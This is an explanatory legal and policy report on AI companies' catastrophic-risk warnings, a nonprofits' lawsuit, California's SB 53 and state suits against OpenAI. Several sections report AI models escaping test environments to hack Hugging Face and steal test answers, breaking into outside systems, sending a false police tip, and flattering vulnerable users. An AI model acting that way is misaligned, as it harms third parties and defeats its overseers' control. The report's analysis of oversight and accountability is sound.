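Coxon anticipated the accusation that such warnings are marketing, writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." A warning works as marketing only if people take it as a sign that the product is powerful, and if that belief brings in more sales, investment or political influence than the alarm drives away. Critics who make the accusation usually add that companies issue the warnings to get these benefits, whatever their private beliefs.

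Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, said Anthropic did not really want a pause and was positioning itself for its share sale. Outlook Business quotes him as saying, "They want people to talk about an option they don't actually plan to take." David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of hypocrisy for comparing AI to nuclear weapons and then racing ahead. Unlike Marcus's accusation, this one allows that Anthropic may mean what it says. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also notes that the call for a pause and the confidential filing came close together.

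A dangerous model is plausibly a powerful one too. A model that can help find flaws in a bank's defences can probably help the bank repair them, so a buyer might reasonably infer one ability from the other.

It is much harder to show that warnings increase sales or investment. Anthropic's value rose from almost $1 trillion in June to about $1.5 trillion at its November offer price, but its revenue was growing fast and it released several models in between. Its shares were not yet trading when it published the June report or when Coxon resigned, so investors' reactions can't be measured from a share price. SpaceX raised $75 billion that June with a prospectus summary that did not mention extinction, which suggests that a developer can attract investors without such a warning. A better test would be to show business buyers the same product page with and without a warning and compare their choices.

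The evidence that warnings attract political attention is clearer. Within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause development. In Britain, the politician Darren Jones called for a treaty on superintelligence. He noted that people disagreed over whether they were hearing about the end of humanity or "marketing hype", and argued that governments should act either way.

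Attention does not necessarily produce the rules a company wants. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports the suspicion that OpenAI and Anthropic are inviting regulation that would favour them as the dominant firms. Three weeks after the resignation, both companies signed a White House accord that asks developers to commission outside safety checks but sets no mandatory timeline or penalty. These light terms somewhat support the critics' suspicion. But California's frontier AI law puts the heaviest duties on the largest developers, which does little to protect them from smaller rivals.

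Some of the warnings also came from people with little to gain. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question was about losing control of advanced AI, the figure was 10%, close to Hubinger's. Many of these researchers had no frontier model to sell. Musk and Altman also first gave warnings before they ran AI companies, although OpenAI's founders later cited the danger as a reason to support their new organisation.

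Coxon resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which might benefit if warnings make every leading developer look more powerful, but that is a weak motive for a post that accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. He also said that executives soften their language in the press and express more fear in private. If he is right, their public statements understate what they believe, whereas a company trying to sell through fear would overstate it.

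The warnings have also hurt the companies, though some of the harm is easy to exaggerate. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two newest models, and the company suspended them for all users for several weeks. The department cited undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, so the order is weak evidence that the government was punishing Anthropic for speaking out. Opposition to data centres has blocked or delayed projects worth about $130 billion, but much of that opposition comes from worries about electricity bills.

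One lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, which is probably why Anthropic specified a "lawful" way to work together. The nonprofits are suing the same companies for failing to stop AI development.

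The accusation of marketing is therefore most persuasive when a company's offer requires no sacrifice, as with a pause that depends on every competitor agreeing. It is less persuasive against estimates of extinction risk, because many people who own no shares in these companies also give them. A company could answer Marcus by slowing down without waiting for its competitors. OpenAI did so briefly when it paused training of its most capable models after one gained limited internet access. It reported that the pause lasted from September 20 to October 1, 2026.

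### The nonprofits' lawsuit

The four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco Superior Court. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, is one of their lawyers. The nonprofits argue that the companies told the truth about the danger and carried on, whereas companies sued for misleading the public are usually accused of hiding a danger. "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," the nonprofits write, after describing the companies' warnings of bioweapons, cyberattacks and human extinction.

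They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The word "unlawful" lets a plaintiff use this law to enforce other laws. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- letting AI build ever more capable versions of itself
- trying to create AI that matches or far surpasses people
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
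- releasing AI that breaks into other people's computers
- releasing AI that its developer could lose control of

The nonprofits also say these practices create a public nuisance, which means harm to a whole community's health or its use of property. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies' knowledge of the danger was central to that case, and the executives' statements could help prove similar knowledge here. For example, Amodei's statements could be used to show that Anthropic had considered the risk of a biological attack.

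The statements are less useful for proving that a disaster will happen. The 25% estimate is an opinion about the whole industry's future, and courts generally want evidence that a threatened harm is likely before they order a company to stop. The nonprofits could answer that a one-in-four chance is far too high when the harm could be irreversible. The companies could also object to particular quotations. Altman spoke in 2015 as a private investor, before OpenAI existed, so a judge may not treat his remarks as OpenAI's own. Marks's disclaimer would raise a similar problem if the nonprofits relied on his posts.

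The recent incidents may therefore help the case more than the quotations do. The nonprofits allege that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in July and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not notice for days. They also cite unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police. OpenAI and Anthropic have each disclosed that their models broke into outside systems. These events better support an order to improve containment than an order to stop building better models.

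The nonprofits want the second kind of order. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they ask the judge to bar each company from developing or deploying systems more capable than its best one on the day they sued, and to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems. Under such an order, Anthropic could keep selling Claude Fable 5.2, which it released three days before the filing. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra five days after the filing, so it might have to prove that it already had a system at least that capable on the day of the filing. The judge would also need some way to compare a model that is better at biology with one that is better at programming. Developers outside the lawsuit, including those in China, could continue building more capable systems.

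The nonprofits must first show that they have a right to sue. Since 2004 California has required private plaintiffs under this law to have lost money or property. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court ruled that a doctors' association could meet this test because it had diverted staff time to deal with an insurer's policy. The nonprofits also claim to have diverted resources from other work to respond to the dangers of AI. Under the 2023 decision, money spent on the lawsuit doesn't count.

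The companies may also argue that California has already decided how to regulate catastrophic risk. Its frontier AI law requires safety frameworks and incident reports but does not ban more capable models. The state's Supreme Court held in 1999 that plaintiffs can't use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted. The court also distinguished between permitting something and failing to ban it, which the nonprofits could cite in response. A judge might still decline to settle a question of national economic policy through a law on business practices.

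Meta declined to comment on the lawsuit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Bot Mutiny reported that, as of November 13, no defendant had filed a response in court and no judge had ruled.

### Whether companies will say less

A company lawyer who reads the complaint might well advise executives to stop giving numbers. The nonprofits quoted an amended version of Anthropic's prospectus two days after its date. They used its statement about insurers, which helps protect Anthropic against lawsuits by its investors, as evidence of how much damage AI could do.

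However, the nonprofits would have sued these companies even if their executives had said nothing. Zuckerberg said much less than Amodei, but they still sued Meta, quoting his mild remarks about keeping control of superintelligence. Against Google, they used a research paper. The difference between 25% and "many important concerns" could still matter at a trial, where each company would have to defend its own conduct.

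Companies also take a legal risk if their executives stay quiet in public but keep discussing the danger in private. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit can usually demand a company's internal messages, and if Coxon is right about what executives say privately, those messages might be more alarming than anything in the complaint. A jury would probably be harsher on a company that had hidden its fears than on one that had published them, as tobacco companies discovered in the 1990s when their internal research on smoking became public.

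Companies would also struggle to silence their staff. Hubinger and Marks spoke under their own names while still employed at Anthropic, and more than a thousand people signed the July letter. A developer that punished staff for speaking out might lose researchers it needs and draw even more attention to the next resignation.

Executives are more likely to change how they phrase their warnings. They could attribute the concern to unnamed experts, as Anthropic did in its prospectus, or describe a danger without estimating its probability. The public would then lose the probability estimates, which are the most informative part of the warnings. Unlike a vague phrase such as "serious risks", estimates let a voter compare 10% with 25%, or ask an executive who gives a lower figure a year later what has changed.

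In California, if a company repairs a hazard after an accident, a plaintiff generally can't use the repair to prove that the company was negligent, because lawmakers did not want to discourage repairs. Lawmakers could give similar protection to honest estimates of catastrophic risk that a company publishes in advance. Victims of a later accident would lose some useful evidence, so the protection would need limits. It could cover the published estimate but not the internal messages behind it, so plaintiffs could still show that a company had privately believed the risk was greater.

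## California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk

California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not limit the ban to particular documents, so a false claim in an advert, a prospectus or an interview could break the law, as could one in a system card.

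SB 53 is the milder successor to a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Legislators weakened it further before passing it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a September 2025 hearing. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and added the good-faith exemption. The committee called the result "very light-touch".

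### Which developers and dangers count

SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer, but the law sets penalties only for large ones. Later fine-tuning counts towards the law's threshold of 10^26 operations, so a developer can't stay below it by splitting training into stages. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million a year that makes a developer "large".

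Suppose Larkspur, the invented company, has trained a frontier model and had revenue of $300 million last year. If it lies about the model's biological risks, it breaks the ban but owes no penalty under SB 53. The state would have to sue under another law, such as the Unfair Competition Law. If Larkspur's revenue had been $600 million, it could be fined up to $1 million for the same lie.

Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. As training methods improve, a company may be able to build an equally dangerous model with less computing power, and SB 53 would not cover the company's statements about that model. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general change which developers the law covers by regulation. The final law instead requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and the legislature decides whether to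 adopt them.

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must exceed the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion in a single incident. The model must also materially contribute to that harm in one of three ways:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
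- evading the control of its developer or user

The words "without meaningful human oversight" leave a large gap in the ban. If a criminal directs a model step by step through a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage, the attack does not fit the second category, and probably not the others. Larkspur might therefore not break this ban by falsely advertising that its model is useless to hackers, though it might break ordinary consumer law.

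The definition also excludes information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage to property. An accident that cut Larkspur's market value by $10 billion but destroyed only $200 million of other people's property would therefore fall below the threshold for property damage.

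### What the public and the state receive

A large developer's safety framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, protects unreleased models from theft, uses outside testers, and manages the risk that a model will evade oversight inside the company. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. But the law leaves the substance of the framework to the company, so a developer could set a very high threshold for danger and still comply by following its own rules.

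Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, giving the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Only large developers have to add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no minimum length or level of detail for these summaries, so a company might argue that two pages are enough, although Anthropic's system cards run to hundreds.

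The public learns less about models that companies use internally. Legislators removed a requirement to publish assessments of the risks from internal use. Instead, the Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries, which only staff with a specific need may read. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the office. From January 2027, the office must report anonymised, combined information about incidents to the legislature and governor each year.

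Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must keep the unredacted versions for five years. An investigator could later ask to see a missing passage, which makes it riskier to hide a bad test result by claiming secrecy.

### A slogan, a false test claim and silence

Suppose Larkspur has revenue of $600 million and advertises "AI you can trust". The ban almost certainly doesn't cover this slogan, because it is puffery and doesn't mention catastrophic risk. "We have catastrophic risk under control" would be easier to challenge. It is still vague, but it is about how Larkspur manages catastrophic risk, and it could mislead people if the company's safety staff had just reported that its safeguards were failing.

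Next, Larkspur announces that an outside laboratory found its model could not help anyone make a biological weapon, but no laboratory has tested the model. This is the clearest violation, and Larkspur could hardly have made the claim in good faith. The case would be less clear if a laboratory had tested an older model and Larkspur's marketing manager honestly believed the result applied to the new one. The exemption requires the statement to be both honest and reasonable, and the manager could have asked a colleague which model was tested.

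Finally, Larkspur says nothing about biological weapons, so the ban does not apply. But as a large developer it must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments in its transparency report, and leaving them out is a separate violation with the same maximum penalty. Publishing only the favourable findings is also risky, because a misleading omission could violate the ban.

A court would also have to decide what makes a false statement "materially" false, which SB 53 does not define. The usual consumer test depends on what buyers would do, and that suits catastrophic risk poorly, so a broader test would work better. The legislature wrote that it wanted to give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information, so a statement could be material if it would affect whether officials intervened.

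### Who can enforce the law

Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53. Customers and competitors can't, and neither can people hurt in an accident, although they may have claims under other laws. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million each. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion:

$17 billion ÷ 132,480 minutes ≈ $128,000 a minute

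At that rate, the company would take in $1 million in about eight minutes. The law does not specify how to count violations, so a false sentence that stayed on a website for 90 days might count once or many times. Even a penalty in the tens of millions of dollars would be small for a company of this size, and bad publicity would probably hurt it more.

SB 53 also helps the attorney general learn of false statements by protecting employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report violations to his office. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report contributed to it. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Legislators removed contractors from this protection, so an outside tester who noticed a false claim would have less legal protection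 than an employee.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Its system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, described it as the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity, although OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached that level.

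The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had then failed to apply the safeguards its own framework required. As Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explains, these were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. The two sides disagreed about when OpenAI had to use them:

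| Reading of the framework | What triggers the safeguards | Did GPT-5.3-Codex need them? |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | High cyber risk | Yes |
| OpenAI | High cyber risk together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods | No, because it had not shown long-range autonomy |

OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 and that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the system card. It based its judgement about autonomy on indirect tests and the views of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

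The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led international comparisons of how well models complete tasks on their own. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said SB 53 required only that a company adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it, so breaking the law would be "especially embarrassing".

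Under SB 53, failing to follow a framework and making a misleading statement about following it are separate violations. The good-faith exemption covers only statements. If a court accepted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's honest belief that it had complied could excuse its public statements that it had, but would not automatically excuse the missing safeguards.

Much would then depend on whether unclear wording is read in the developer's favor. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. The same approach would make sense for a framework, even though it isn't a contract with the public, because otherwise a developer could gain by writing vague promises and explaining them after a release. OpenAI could reasonably respond that safety policies deal with new problems and that no company can foresee every combination of abilities. But SB 53 already lets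 developers change their frameworks if they publish and justify the change, so OpenAI would have been in a stronger position if it had rewritten the passage before releasing the model.

The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public ruling has settled which reading was right.

### The July break-in and the limits of incident reporting

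In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, while trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Johnston as saying the model that attacked Hugging Face "clearly has long-range autonomy". If so, OpenAI would by then have had to use the extra safeguards even under its narrower reading of its framework. But these were newer models, so the break-in does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February.

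Several safety experts also thought the models had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyber risk. Johnston agreed but said this could be disputed, since the threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the models might have used only some kinds. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

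Since January, California's SB 53 has required large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so OpenAI's was no longer voluntary there when Nolan described it that way. Failing to halt when the framework required it could bring a penalty. In August, OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger controls (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

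OpenAI may not have had to report the July break-in to the state as a critical safety incident. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the reported harm was stolen data. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only if there are more than 50 victims or $1 billion of damage. Otherwise, the break-in would count only if the models deceived OpenAI to get round its controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law excludes such deception in a test designed to produce it. This test was designed to measure hacking, so the state could argue that the exclusion did not apply. It would still have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI, which is different from escaping through a software flaw.

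The reporting rules work poorly for near misses because legislators narrowed them to cover mostly incidents in which someone was hurt. An escape that injures nobody may still be the best warning of a harmful one.

A month after the break-in, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025. It proposed requiring companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity standards throughout development. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" by raising costs for smaller competitors, but might also be necessary. Monitoring would fill a gap, and legislators could reduce Kimura's concern by keeping the revenue threshold at $500 million.

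### New York, Connecticut and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) noted that SB 53 mirrored the New York bill, which was still unsigned. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report an incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. California allows 15 days. New York's attorney general will be able to sue over false statements and missing reports.

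Connecticut's SB 5 is a broader AI law with few rules for frontier developers. Its main provision for them protects employees who report catastrophic risks, while its consumer notices cover uses such as companion chatbots. A Connecticut resident who wants to know whether a model could help build a weapon would still rely on documents that developers publish under other states' laws.

The EU's AI Act entitles businesses to more information than SB 53 does. A company that builds its own system on a general-purpose model has a right to documentation explaining what the model can and cannot do. A European bank could use this right before connecting a model to customers' accounts. SB 53 gives businesses no such right, so they get the same published report as everyone else.

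Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Those that sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, write a safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They send these to the AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk. European officials may therefore receive much fuller reports than Californian officials do, but the public has a weaker right to see them than in California.

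| Law | What customers can read | What officials receive privately | Liability for false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; report with each new frontier model | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety framework and similar disclosures | Incident reports | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
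| Connecticut, SB 5 | Notices about particular uses | Employees' reports of danger | The state's general ban on deceptive trade practices |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Documentation for businesses that build on a model; some summaries | Full frameworks, model reports and incident reports | Up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater, for misleading the Commission |

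The EU's maximum fine is far larger. If Anthropic's revenue continued at the rate of its third quarter, it would reach $68 billion in a year:

3% × $68 billion ≈ $2 billion

That is about 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation. But the European fine applies to misleading information given to the Commission, and misleading adverts fall under Europe's general consumer law. California's penalty covers misleading statements a large developer makes to anyone about catastrophic risk.

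### Harms outside the definitions

California's definition of catastrophic risk covers only harm from a single incident. If chatbots contributed to 1,000 separate deaths over ten years, none of those deaths would count towards the threshold of 50. The definition also leaves out mass unemployment, the gradual concentration of wealth, and political manipulation that slowly weakens a democracy. It would exclude the federal government's lawful use of AI to entrench its own power, both because there would be no single incident and because the definition exempts lawful federal activity.

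The EU defines systemic risk more broadly, to include large negative effects on fundamental rights or "society as a whole". Under the code of practice, developers must always assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also consider other risks, so European disclosures could cover some of the slower harms.

Even the EU's definition ties the risk to the abilities of particular models. But people could also lose control gradually, if thousands of companies and governments each handed a few decisions to AI over 30 years, until people could no longer take those decisions back. No single model would have caused the loss, and each handover might have been lawful and sensible. This outcome could be an existential catastrophe, yet these laws do not clearly require any developer to describe it. Anthropic's prospectus mentioned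 the concentration of power and wealth because it could affect the business, but SB 53 would not have required that disclosure.

### Whether the ban rewards silence

A cautious lawyer might tell Larkspur to say as little as possible, since nobody can prove a statement false if the company never made it. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute supports this advice. OpenAI rated the model High in cybersecurity despite lacking definitive evidence, and the Midas Project based its complaint on that rating. A less cautious company could have avoided the dispute by giving the model a lower rating until it had definitive evidence.

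The duty to publish partly answers this objection for large developers, because omitting the required risk summary carries the same maximum penalty as lying in it. The good-faith exemption also protects honest estimates that turn out to be wrong. Suppose Larkspur reported a 2% chance that its safeguards would fail, and they did fail. The failure would not make the estimate false, and the exemption would excuse the company if it had tested the safeguards carefully and described the tests honestly.

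The penalty is also too small to frighten a large company into silence. Suppose Larkspur thought that publishing a detailed assessment carried a 5% chance of the maximum penalty for one violation:

5% × $1 million = $50,000

The penalty would be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so it would also do little to discourage lies. Private lawsuits over a large accident give companies a stronger reason for caution, and SB 53's exemption doesn't stop a plaintiff from using a published estimate as evidence.

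The objection is more persuasive as a criticism of vagueness, because a developer has to publish something but can choose general language that is hard to prove false. "We apply appropriate safeguards to models that pose serious risks" commits a company to very little, while a precise threshold gives a watchdog something to check. Legislators could fix this without raising the penalty by requiring developers to publish in advance the test scores at which they expect to act.

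Smaller frontier developers can still say almost nothing about catastrophic risk, because their transparency reports don't have to include a risk summary. Executives of large developers can also choose not to disclose their personal estimates of the chance of human extinction. SB 53 probably gives them little extra reason to withhold these estimates, since a forecast about the whole industry is not clearly a statement about their own company's models.

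### Federal preemption and enforcement up to December 2026

Federal law can override, or preempt, a state law, and SB 53 does not apply where this happens. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general, including California's Rob Bonta, opposed a proposal to preempt state AI laws through a defence bill, according to *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). Congress passed the bill without the proposal. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Such an order doesn't cancel a state law by itself.

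*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that by mid-November 2026, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI bill that OpenAI and Anthropic supported. The federal government had begun a self-regulatory safety framework for the industry, and *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) describes companies starting to adopt it. A voluntary framework doesn't ordinarily preempt a state statute. California's Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow an equally strict federal standard for reporting incidents, but the ban on misleading statements would still apply.

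California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI in September, after the July break-in, and served the company with a subpoena at the end of the month. His office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On the day he served the subpoena, Bonta said his team was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

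Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it had endangered the public and misled people about its safety practices. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major developer has identified. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists claims for unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta asked for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the amount available under the Unfair Competition Law, so 400 violations would match SB 53's maximum for one.

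Under the older law, Bonta can ask for court orders and the return of money, whereas SB 53 provides only a penalty for a developer's violations. He also doesn't have to prove that a false statement concerned a catastrophe on the scale SB 53 requires. If a company argues that SB 53 was meant to replace remedies under existing law, Bonta can respond that SB 53 leaves them intact. The same response is available to Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, the nonprofits suing five developers. As of early December 2026, California had announced no penalty under SB 53, so no court had yet decided what counts as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

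## State lawsuits over OpenAI's safety claims

Ten states accuse OpenAI of misleading the public, relying on laws older and broader than SB 53. Florida sued on June 1, 2026, eight more states on October 14, and California on November 16. No ruling had emerged in any of the cases by early December, so the states' accounts remain allegations except where OpenAI has confirmed them.

In the first nine lawsuits, the states mostly allege harm to individuals, blaming ChatGPT for suicides, violent crimes, dangerous medical advice and emotional dependence among teenagers. They also accuse OpenAI of misleading people about how carefully it tests its models, and California's case is entirely about models that escaped the company's control.

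### What Florida has to prove

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County. He relies mainly on Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) uses a test from the state's Supreme Court, under which a statement or omission is deceptive if it is "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances" and works to the consumer's detriment. This is close to the FTC's test, and under Florida's statute judges must give great weight to the FTC's interpretations. OpenAI will therefore probably argue that its vaguer slogans are puffery.

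Uthmeier wants up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation counts as wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so he doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended to mislead. He also accuses OpenAI of fraud, which is harder to prove because he must show that people relied on a false statement and were harmed as a result.

To win his claim for unfair practices, Uthmeier must show that OpenAI caused substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably have avoided it, and that no benefit outweighed it. He does not have to show that OpenAI made a false statement. This test suits an accusation about conduct, such as releasing a model after too little testing, better than one about an advert.

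### OpenAI's statements and Florida's evidence

Uthmeier does not always match his evidence to a particular statement. The closest pairings are:

| OpenAI's statement | Where it appeared | Florida's evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI's page on its approach to safety | Former staff describe rushed tests and disbanded safety teams |
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | LinkedIn | Researchers posing as teenagers got plans for drug use and self-harm; the free version does not check ages |
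| GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Altman, August 2025 | Chatbots, including ChatGPT, misrepresented the news in about 45% of answers in an international study |
| ChatGPT's agent "surpasses human performance by a significant margin" at data science | OpenAI's blog, July 2025 | ChatGPT invented court cases and gave wrong tax advice |
| ChatGPT can help run a 2,000-acre farm | Adverts, 2026 | The adverts don't mention that ChatGPT can be wrong |

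The data science claim is specific enough to test, but Uthmeier's evidence doesn't contradict it, because a model can outperform people at data analysis and still invent court cases. Altman's remark about experts is probably puffery. OpenAI can answer the complaint about the farming adverts by pointing to the warnings in its terms of use about mistakes, although a disclaimer elsewhere may not correct a misleading advert.

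The statement about teenagers is the most open to challenge, because it concerns safety and names the people it covers. When eight other states made similar accusations in October, OpenAI replied that its model for teenagers has safeguards designed to reduce exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual content. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, also quotes the company as saying that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that they spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. Uthmeier's case, however, depends on unusual users rather than the typical ones these figures describe.

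### Safety testing and the promise of computing power

Florida Attorney General Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI falsely claimed that ChatGPT is adequately tested for safety. His main example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. He says the company learned that Google was about to release a new model and moved its own launch to the day before Google's. He also says that OpenAI then cut months of testing to one week and that Altman overruled staff who asked for more time. An employee said the company had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". When the Washington Post reported the shortened tests in July 2024, OpenAI said it had not cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

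A short test does not by itself make a statement false, and Uthmeier does not tie this allegation to particular wording, so a judge may ask what OpenAI told consumers about the length or quality of its tests. He does cite OpenAI's safety framework, which he says required extensive evaluation and outside auditors for high-risk systems. OpenAI could answer that it rated GPT-4o only "medium" risk, so those requirements did not apply.

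The tests also don't match the injuries. The team that Uthmeier describes as rushed was checking for catastrophic risks, but he blames GPT-4o for deaths in which it allegedly encouraged vulnerable people. That fault is connected with its tendency to agree with users, and OpenAI has since admitted that one version gave responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Another month of bioweapons tests would probably not have found it.

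Uthmeier's most precise allegation about catastrophic risk concerns OpenAI's "superalignment" team, set up to work on controlling AI far more capable than people. He alleges that OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to the team but provided only 1% to 2%, mostly on its oldest machines. In its July 2023 announcement, OpenAI made a narrower promise of 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, spread over four years.

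The difference could matter a great deal. Suppose the computing power secured by July 2023 came to 100 units, which would entitle the team to 20 units, or 5 a year. If OpenAI's total use had since grown to 300 units a year, the team's share would be:

5 ÷ 300 ≈ 1.7%

The team could therefore have received a share within Uthmeier's range while OpenAI was keeping its promise. But OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year into the four-year period, so it would have to show that other safety researchers received the rest of the promised computing power. Even if OpenAI broke the promise, a court may doubt that the pledge was material to consumers, because few people choose a chatbot based on how its maker allocates computing power.

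Much of this evidence comes from an April 2026 New Yorker article and other press reports, some of which rely on unnamed sources. Uthmeier will need witnesses or internal documents to prove the claims at trial. Several of the alleged lies were told to OpenAI's directors. In December 2022, for instance, Altman allegedly assured the board that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4 when the panel had not approved all of them. That statement might help show what Altman knew, but it did not deceive a customer.

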